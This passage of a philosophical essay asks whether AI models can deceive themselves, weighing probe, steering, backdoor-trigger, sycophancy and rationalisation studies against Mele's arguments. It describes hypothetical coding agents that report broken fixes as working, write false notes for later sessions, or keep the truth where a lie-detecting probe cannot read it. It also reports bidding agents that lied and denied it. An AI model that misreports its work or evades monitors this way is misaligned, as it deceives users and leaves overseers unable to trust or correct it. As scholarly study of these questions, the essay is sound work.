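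The gap can be much larger for common misconceptions. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), measures based on the output scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on a set of questions that invite popular errors, while probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94. On three sets of more ordinary questions, the two approaches performed about equally well. The paper's explanation is that the model confidently asserts the misconception, so its output reflects what it believes and not what is correct.

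On that explanation, the model has only one belief, which is false. The probe learned from correct answers, so it may be using a feature that distinguishes misconceptions from facts but that the model doesn't treat as a reason for doubt. Similarly, a linguist might be able to predict from a person's word choices when that person is wrong, even though the person doesn't suspect it.

### Voices and cold water

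Psychologists have also tried to show that people hold a true belief they deny. In *Self-deception*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) proposed that a self-deceiver holds two contradictory beliefs at the same time, is unaware of one of them, and has a motive for being unaware of it. They tested this by playing recorded voices to 60 students and asking them whose voice each was.

Some students failed to recognise their own voice, but their skin's electrical conductance changed slightly, as it usually does when people hear themselves. Gur and Sackeim took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the skin's reaction as evidence of the other. In a second experiment, they first gave another 60 students an experience of success or failure. Those who had failed made more mistakes about their own voice, and those who had succeeded made more mistakes about other people's, which suggested that a motive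 was involved.

Mele objects that a skin response may show only a sensitivity that falls short of belief. The threshold for reacting physically to a voice might be lower than the threshold for recognising it, even unconsciously. *Voice recognition and self-deception* (Gibbins and Douglas, 1985) also reported almost the same results with voices other than the listener's own, so the response may have been to familiar voices in general.

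The two psychologists replied that Mele seemed to accept only a person's own report as evidence of belief, which would make hidden beliefs impossible to test. Mele answered that actions and physical responses can be evidence of belief, but that he objected to what they had inferred from these particular responses.

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, looked at behaviour instead. They asked 38 students to hold a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could bear it, once before exercise and once after. Between trials, they told some students that people with healthy hearts tolerate the cold longer after exercise, and told others the opposite.

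The students' tolerance tended to shift in whichever direction indicated good health, but most of them denied trying to change it. According to the Stanford University News Service, the few who admitted trying were less confident that their hearts were healthy. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of those who denied trying believed they hadn't tried, but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had.

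Mele accepts that the students tried and that most of the denials were sincere. But he thinks the hidden belief adds nothing to the explanation. We can explain the shift by supposing only that the students wanted a good result and thought a change in tolerance would be a sign of one. They need not also have believed they were trying to produce that change. Similarly, someone might enrol in law school to win her parents' love while believing she is just interested in law. Her desire can affect her choice even if no part of her believes that it does.

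Tversky later described self-deception in terms closer to Mele's. According to the Stanford University News Service, he called it "a failure to transmit information" at a 1993 colloquium, rather than a direct contradiction between two beliefs. He compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't tell the production department everything it needs to know. *Effort denial in self-deception* also proposes an account that doesn't require contradictory beliefs, in which people are uncertain whether they chose an action or their body was responsible, and give more weight to whichever explanation suits them.

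### Testing a probe by changing the activations

Both of Mele's objections apply to probes. A probe that seems to detect the thought "the fix is broken" may be detecting something else that accompanies broken fixes, just as the skin response may have detected familiarity. And if the agent's belief that the fix works, together with its preference for success, explains everything it does, there is no reason to attribute a second belief to it.

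But researchers can test a network in a way that Gur and Sackeim could not test a student. A probe usually finds a direction in the activations along which two groups of examples differ. Researchers can push the activations along that direction and see whether the model behaves differently. If they push the coding agent's representation of not-p towards p and the agent stops looking for further bugs, the representation was helping to explain its behavior. If the push changes nothing, Mele's second objection still applies.

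A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so the experiment needs a control. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares the effect of pushing along the probe's direction with that of pushing along random ones. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* also checks whether a push affects the probability of correct words more than that of random words.

Probes have passed this kind of test in some studies, including Mendozza and Søgaard's, and failed it in others. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe could detect when a mistake had spread through a model's reasoning, but shifting the model's activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than shifting them in random directions. The researchers intervened at only one layer, so the model may still have used the information elsewhere. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that a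 model's activations clearly registered a corrupted step in its reasoning, but treats whether the layers that produce the answer use that information as a separate question.

Showing that a change to a representation alters behaviour is not enough to show that the representation is a belief. A reflex also affects behaviour, and a vague sense of familiarity might too. For the representation to count as a belief that the fix is broken, changing it should have a range of effects that fit that content. The agent should bet differently, choose different tests and draw different conclusions about the rest of the program.

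### Two policies and Nyoma's *Rift*

A network can also learn to answer falsely when a certain trigger appears in the prompt and truthfully otherwise. These conflicting answers need not reflect conflicting beliefs. A shopkeeper who tells customers the real price and tax inspectors a lower one has two policies but only one belief about the price. It is harder to determine whether the network still represents the truth while it gives the false answer.

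Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looked for signs of this in two sizes of GPT-2, an early, very small language model. One copy learned to answer simple factual questions correctly, but wrongly when the word "TRIGGER" came first. Another learned only the wrong answers. Nyoma assumed that this second copy, the "naive liar", had no internal truth to conflict with what it said.

The measure was residual rank. A layer's activations form a table with a row for each token. A standard mathematical procedure breaks such a table into independent patterns and gives each pattern a strength, σ. Residual rank is the share of the total strength that lies outside the eight strongest patterns:

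RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …)

It is low when a few patterns account for nearly everything. Nyoma averaged it over all the layers and expected it to rise when a network had to maintain both the truth and a lie. These were the results for questions the networks had not seen in training:

| Network and prompt | Answer | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned both answers, no trigger | True | 0.076 | 0.082 |
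| Learned both answers, trigger | False | 0.165 | 0.178 |
| Learned only false answers | False | 0.077 | 0.078 |

The network that answered falsely when given a trigger had 2.1 to 2.3 times the residual rank of the network that had learned only false answers. Since both gave false answers, Nyoma attributes the difference to a conflict with what the first network knew.

The trigger could explain the difference, because only the middle row's prompts contained it. It made them longer, and residual rank rises with length. A table with ten rows has at most ten patterns. If all ten were equally strong, residual rank would be 0.2, and with twelve it would be 0.33. Real patterns are far from equally strong, but for questions this short, a few extra tokens could still raise residual rank a lot. A better comparison would include a network that had learned to answer truthfully both with and without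 the trigger.

Nyoma controlled for length in a newer model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, but not in GPT-2. In that experiment, the false answers came from instructions to play a part in a story. Adding a repeated filler word to the honest prompts reduced the ratio from 1.49 to 1.33, but the false answer still had the higher residual rank for all 20 facts, so length alone is unlikely to explain the result in Qwen. However, a repeated word adds less variety than story instructions, so the content of the prompts could still be responsible.

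The result held for role-played falsehoods in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and for a bluffing game in which models generated their own false answers. All of these tests used simple facts such as capital cities. In the smallest of the newer models, residual rank was also higher when the model gave a wrong answer because it had not learned the correct one, so in that model residual rank partly reflected uncertainty.

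Even if residual rank does detect conflict, it would more naturally indicate lying than self-deception. Nothing in the study suggests that a network believed its false answers. The evidence that it represented the truth while lying is also weak, since Nyoma could read the true answer from GPT-2's middle layers only 5% to 15% of the time.

Interventions did little better. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adding the direction that distinguished lies from honest answers never produced a plausible lie in eight attempts, and subtracting it never restored the true answer in eight more. A similar intervention on GPT-2 small raised the number of true answers from an average of 7.7 out of 20 to 10. The detected difference explains little of what the networks said, so Mele's second objection applies to most of this evidence.

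*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that, in four models, the points where the reasoning turned towards agreeing with a user's mistake were easier to detect than the points where it turned towards the right answer, by between 3 and 13.5 percentage points. The paper suggests that a model must suppress what it knows in order to agree, and that this leaves a trace. If so, the trace should be stronger when the model is more confident of the right answer.

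### What would show that a network believes both

These studies mostly compare what a model represents with what it says, so at best they provide evidence of one belief and a contrary statement. To show that the coding agent has contradictory beliefs, researchers would need evidence that it believes p and separate evidence that it believes not-p.

Researchers could begin by looking for behaviour that no single degree of belief explains. Suppose the agent accepts an even bet that its fix works when deciding whether to release the program, but accepts an even bet that the same fix is broken when deciding what to repair next, with no change in its evidence. The first bet requires a degree of belief above 0.5 that the fix works, and the second requires one below 0.5, so no single value explains both unless the agent treats bets differently in the two settings. Researchers could check for that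 with fixes in which the agent has no stake.

They could then intervene on the two representations separately. If weakening the representation of p changed only the agent's decisions about release, and weakening the representation of not-p changed only its decisions about repairs, the two would have separate effects on the agent's decisions, which would answer both of Mele's objections. The agent would have two contradictory belief-like states within one conversation, separated by something like the boundary Davidson proposed for people.

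The agent still wouldn't be in an impossible state of mind, because neither decision would draw on both representations. The researchers could try to get the agent to use both representations at once by showing it its two bets and asking whether the fix works. If it gave up one of the bets, the contradiction would have lasted only while the representations were used separately. If it wrote that the fix both works and doesn't work, and went on acting both ways, we would have reason to doubt that it had a settled belief about the fix. Schwitzgebel's description of people as "in-between believing" would fit it better.

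Conflicting representations alone don't create the static paradox, in its strict form, for a network. Whether some networks have contradictory beliefs that they keep apart depends on their structure, and experiments like these could answer that question. So far, different thresholds, unfinished calculations and ordinary lying explain most of the conflicts researchers have found.

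## Whether the dynamic paradox arises when training or reasoning produces the bias

The dynamic paradox is about how a self-deceiver comes to believe p. It arises only if one party both plans the deception and falls for it, because a victim who knows the plan should see through it. If nobody planned the coding agent's confidence in its fix, or if somebody other than the agent did, the paradox does not arise. One party could fill both roles during training, within a single answer, or over several sessions.

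### Training without a plan

Developers sometimes set out to give a model a false belief, as when Slocum and colleagues trained Llama to accept that cakes bake at 450°F. The researchers knew the right temperature throughout, so the deceivers and the victim were different parties, as in ordinary deception.

Training can also produce a false belief that nobody intended. Suppose the coding agent's reward depends partly on whether readers approve of its reports, and readers like to hear that a repair succeeded. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, may then strengthen whatever leads the agent to explain away failed tests, until the agent does so routinely. The developers only wanted useful software, the optimiser has no beliefs or intentions, and the agent never chose its bias.

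An agent could in principle influence its own training. Suppose it wants to become more confident in its fixes and expects the developers to reward some of its outputs. It fills its reasoning with reassurance, hoping that training will make the habit permanent. The agent would then be both deceiver and deceived, but its knowledge of the plan wouldn't stop the plan from working, because the optimiser adjusts the weights in the same way whatever the agent knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Johnston calls such processes "autonomous means". An atheist who sets out to believe in God relies on one, the tendency to believe what one practises.

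### Hiding a lie by believing it

Evolution also selects without planning. Trivers argues that natural selection favoured self-deception because it makes people better at deceiving others. In a passage that Mele quotes, Trivers lists shifty eyes, sweaty palms and a croaky voice as signs that someone is knowingly lying. People who are unaware of their own deception don't show these signs. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, add that self-deceivers avoid the mental effort of keeping up a lie and may face milder retaliation if others find out. Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by separating conscious from unconscious memories and attitudes, so the truth may remain somewhere in the person's mind.

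Mele doesn't try to settle whether the hypothesis is true, but he denies that it supports the dual-belief requirement. The deceiver's advantage comes from not consciously believing the truth. Believing it unconsciously doesn't help further, and might even produce its own signs, like the skin responses that Gur and Sackeim measured. So if natural selection favours subtle deceivers, it should favour people who believe only the falsehood.

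Some evidence from people supports the hypothesis. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, asked students in tutorial groups to predict their own and each other's marks and rankings on the next assignment. Peers tended to overestimate students who overestimated themselves and underestimate those who underestimated themselves. This suggests that people take others' overconfidence at face value. But a student can be overconfident without a motive, and none of the students in the study had a lie to hide.

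Critics of the hypothesis, surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that people are poor at detecting lies anyway. They add that not caring about the truth would hide a lie equally well and let the liar keep his accurate information. Van Leeuwen thinks the capacity for self-deception is a by-product of how the mind works and that evolution did not select for it.

Training could create a similar pressure. Suppose developers penalise the coding agent whenever a probe finds that it represents a fix as broken while reporting success. The agent could avoid the penalty by reporting failures honestly, keeping the truth in a form that the probe doesn't detect, or coming to represent the broken fix as working. The last would correspond to what Trivers describes, and Mele's reply would apply to it. A probe might find any remaining representation of the truth, so training against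 a thorough enough probe would favour an agent that no longer represented the truth. If the optimiser selected the bias because it misled the agent in this way, the bias might also have the function of misleading, as Krstić's account requires.

The analogy is weaker when nobody looks inside the network. A croaky voice or sweaty palms can reveal that a person is lying, but a model can write a confident false sentence without any such sign. A grader who reads only the final report therefore gives the agent no reason to believe what it writes. The nearest equivalent is the chain of thought, where some of the agents that Taraz and colleagues studied admitted that a claim was false before making it. Penalising such admissions might lead the agent to stop believing them, or only to stop writing them down.

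In evolution, the people detecting lies are also under selection, whereas developers may use the same probe throughout training. An agent could then get past the probe by keeping the truth where the probe can't read it, and could still use the truth in later work. So training against a fixed detector may produce better-hidden lies more readily than false beliefs. Neither outcome requires the agent to plan to deceive itself.

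### Early commitment to an answer

A plan could also form while a model is answering a question. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Parsa Mirtaheri and Mikhail Belkin gave three small models (Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B) multiple-choice questions on algebra, science, common sense and general knowledge. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again with a hint pointing to each option in turn.

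Each hint was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly given earlier, or a formatting label that marked an option as correct. The supposed earlier answer was the most effective and the label the least. Models switched answers most often on common-sense questions and least often on algebra problems.

Mirtaheri and Belkin call a response "motivated" if the model chose the hinted option but had chosen a different one without the hint. They left out cases where the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. They trained probes to predict whether the model would switch to the hinted option, using activations from just before it began to reason.

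They measured the probes' success by AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen case where the model switches than to one where it doesn't. Guessing would score 50%, and the probes scored between 65% and 82%. On the narrower task of telling switches from cases where the model would have chosen the hinted option anyway, the probes did about as well as another model, GPT-5 nano, that had read the whole chain of thought.

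Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that a model may commit itself to an answer early and then write a justification for it. If so, the reasoning would resemble that of someone carrying out a plan. But a probe could reach these scores without detecting any commitment. Suppose a set contains 100 hard questions and 100 easy ones, and the model switches on 60 of the hard ones and 20 of the easy ones. Take one random switch and one random non-switch, and a probe that can detect only whether a question is hard:

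- The switch is on a hard question and the non-switch on an easy one in 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of pairs. The probe ranks all of these correctly.
- Both questions are hard, or both are easy, in 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12 of pairs. The probe can only guess, so it gets half of these right.
- Its AUC is 1/2 + 5/24, or about 71%.

This probe would detect that the model was unsure of its answer and therefore easy to influence. We can similarly predict that a thin glass will break if someone drops it, without attributing an intention to the glass. A reliable prediction made before the reasoning starts is evidence of a disposition, but showing that the model also had an intention would take more evidence.

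Mele says that intending to do something involves being settled on doing it, or at least on trying to. A father may want to take his daughter to a midnight dance and his son to a midnight film, but he intends neither until he decides. An intention in a model should also do more than make an answer more probable. If the model were settled on defending option B, we would expect it to look for another argument when the first one failed, and to stop when it had a good enough case.

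Even a model settled on answering B might lack the intention that the paradox requires. It might intend only to give the hinted answer and persuade whoever reads the explanation. To deceive itself intentionally, it would have to write the explanation in order to change its own belief. Beth chose which memories of her father to dwell on without aiming at any belief, and a model could choose an answer in the same way.

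### Whether the model hides the hint from itself

Another result might seem to show a model hiding something from itself. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to recover which option the hint had pointed to. In one illustrative case, Qwen answered general-knowledge questions with an expert's hint. At one middle layer, the probe's accuracy was 0.99 at the start of the reasoning, fell close to chance (0.25) in the middle, and rose to 0.95 near the end. They interpret this as the model returning to the hint when it is about to answer.

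The hint stayed in the prompt, where the model could consult it at any time. The fall in probe accuracy shows only that the hint was hard to read from the activations at that point, not that the model resembled a self-deceiver who puts a plan out of his mind while it takes effect. Recovering the hint at the end also does not show that the model had committed to the hinted option, since probes could usually recover the hint from Qwen and Gemma even when the model had rejected it.

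The probes also did not test whether the model knew the right answer. A hint could be correct, so switching to it could correct a mistake. An expert's opinion is also a reason to change one's mind, so following it need not involve bias, let alone a motive. The study therefore gives good evidence that a chain of thought can omit something that influenced the answer, but it doesn't show that the model believed the unhinted answer while arguing for the hinted one.

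*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* proposes a stricter requirement for deception that a model initiates, which is that the prospect of misleading the listener must help cause the model's choice. For self-deception, the prospect of changing its own later belief would have to help cause the model's slanted reasoning. Researchers could test this by telling the model, in half the trials, that they will delete its reasoning before it answers. Nobody else would see the reasoning in either half. If the reasoning were equally slanted in both halves, the model probably did not slant it because of its effect on the model's later belief.

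Suppose a model passed this test and even wrote, "I will now convince myself that the answer is B." Every later step of its reasoning could use that sentence, but whether the plan would fail is an empirical question. The paradox assumes that self-deceivers stop trusting an argument once they know why it was made, and models may not. GPT-4o's ratings of Putin moved towards the essay it had written even though Lehr and colleagues told it to ignore the essay. If a model's beliefs respond to its own text as those ratings did, writing a one-sided argument would be another of Johnston's autonomous means, and the model could deceive itself without hiding its plan.

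### Ike's diary and an agent's notes

The clearest case of intentional self-deception in Mele's article takes weeks. Ike is a forgetful prankster who can imitate other people's handwriting and has fooled friends by adding false entries to their diaries. He decides to play the same trick on himself and writes in his own diary that he was particularly brilliant in class, knowing that this is false and expecting to forget it. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it.

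Ike deceived himself as intentionally as he had deceived his friends. As with the official who destroys her records, neither paradox arises because the self that deceives and the self that is deceived exist at different times. Some philosophers, including Davidson, doubt that a case like this is self-deception at all. Mele suggests a version that might change their minds, in which Ike was embarrassed by his performance that day and meant the entry ironically, but wrote it partly because he longed to think of himself as exceptionally intelligent.

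A coding agent could do something similar. Suppose it works on a program in daily sessions and remembers earlier work only through a file of notes. On Monday it knows that its fix is broken, but it writes "fix confirmed, all tests pass" because it wants Tuesday's session to move on to other work. On Tuesday it reads the note, believes it and builds on the fix. This plan would be easier to carry out than Ike's, because Ike had to hope that he would forget, whereas the agent will lose everything from Monday that isn't in the notes.

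On Tuesday, the agent doesn't meet Mele's four conditions, because it reads the note without bias and the note is good evidence that the fix works. If this is self-deception, it is because Monday's agent intended to fool Tuesday's and the two are the same agent.

Agents already write instructions for their own later use. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents competed for contracts in 50 simulated bidding scenarios. Each agent had a private profile of its abilities, and a client chose between two bidders based on what they said. Afterwards, the agent reflected on the session and rewrote the text that guided its strategy, but its weights did not change.

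Even before this revision, and without permission to deceive, each of the six models made at least one false claim in at least 84% of single-round sessions. When agents had permission, rewriting the strategy raised the success rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max from 12% to 56%, and its false claims also became more frequent. Ying and colleagues also report that agents made excuses for their deception, and that some denied being dishonest under sustained competition. They call these denials self-deception.

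A liar would also deny lying, so the denial doesn't show that the agent believed it had been honest. The rewritten strategies also needn't have misled the agents that used them. If a strategy says to exaggerate one's experience, the next session knows it is exaggerating and deceives only the client. The case would be like Ike's if the agent instead wrote "you have ten years' experience", knowing this to be false, and a later session made the claim sincerely.

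### The self in an agent's self-deception

Whether the agent with the false note deceives itself or another agent depends on what the self is. Beckmann and Butlin's candidates include the underlying model, a single conversation or session, and the persona. A model's use of "I" doesn't determine which of these is the self. According to *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), "I" refers to something larger than the conversation when the model talks about learning from its users, and to something within the conversation when the model mentions what it said earlier.

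*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) points out that two agents can share a persona while building up different memories, and that an agent can keep its history when developers replace the model it runs on. This suggests a further candidate, the agent together with its stored memories. The candidates give different answers about who reads the false note:

| What the self is | The next session, on the same model | The next session, on a new model | A stranger's session, on the same model |
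|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Same self | Different self | Same self |
| The session | Different self | Different self | Different self |
| The persona | Same self, if the persona is the same | Same self, if the persona is the same | Same self, if the persona is the same |
| The agent and its memories | Same self | Same self | Different self |

If the self is the weights, an agent that misled a stranger's agent would be deceiving itself whenever both ran on the same model, which is hard to accept. Treating a shared persona as the self raises much the same problem. If the self is the session, which is close to the view Beckmann and Butlin favour, the false note is an ordinary lie to a successor. If the self is the agent together with its memories, the case is closest to that of Ike, who has one continuing history and will live with the result of his trick.

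That candidate has its own difficulty, because the memories that make two sessions one self include the false note. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* allows that an agent can hold beliefs in external memory. If the note counts as a belief as soon as the agent writes it, then for the rest of Monday the agent believes p in its file and not-p in its current reasoning, and the static paradox would threaten to return. But a sentence in a file functions as a belief only when the agent relies on it, and the agent doesn't rely on the note on Monday.

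The agent may also have a view about what it is. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models to identify "I" with one of five things, including their weights, a single instance and their whole model family, to find out whether this changes their behaviour. An agent that identified with its current instance would think of Tuesday's session as somebody else, so it would intend to deceive a successor even if the two sessions were in fact one self. Similarly, if Ike wrote a false entry in his own diary, believing it was a friend's, he would deceive himself while intending to deceive someone else.

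In all these cases, the planner has either forgotten the plan or is a different self from the victim. The paradox is harder to avoid if the self is the weights and two sessions run at the same time. One session could plant the false note while another reads it, so a single self would be both carrying out the plan and falling for it. The plan could still work, because neither session can access the other's activations.

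The division between a model's sessions resembles the divided minds that intentionalists proposed for people. Intentionalists could accept this division because we already need it to explain why a model can't tell one user what another has just said. But Krstić's objection to divided minds still applies, because one session does all the deceiving and another is the only one fooled.
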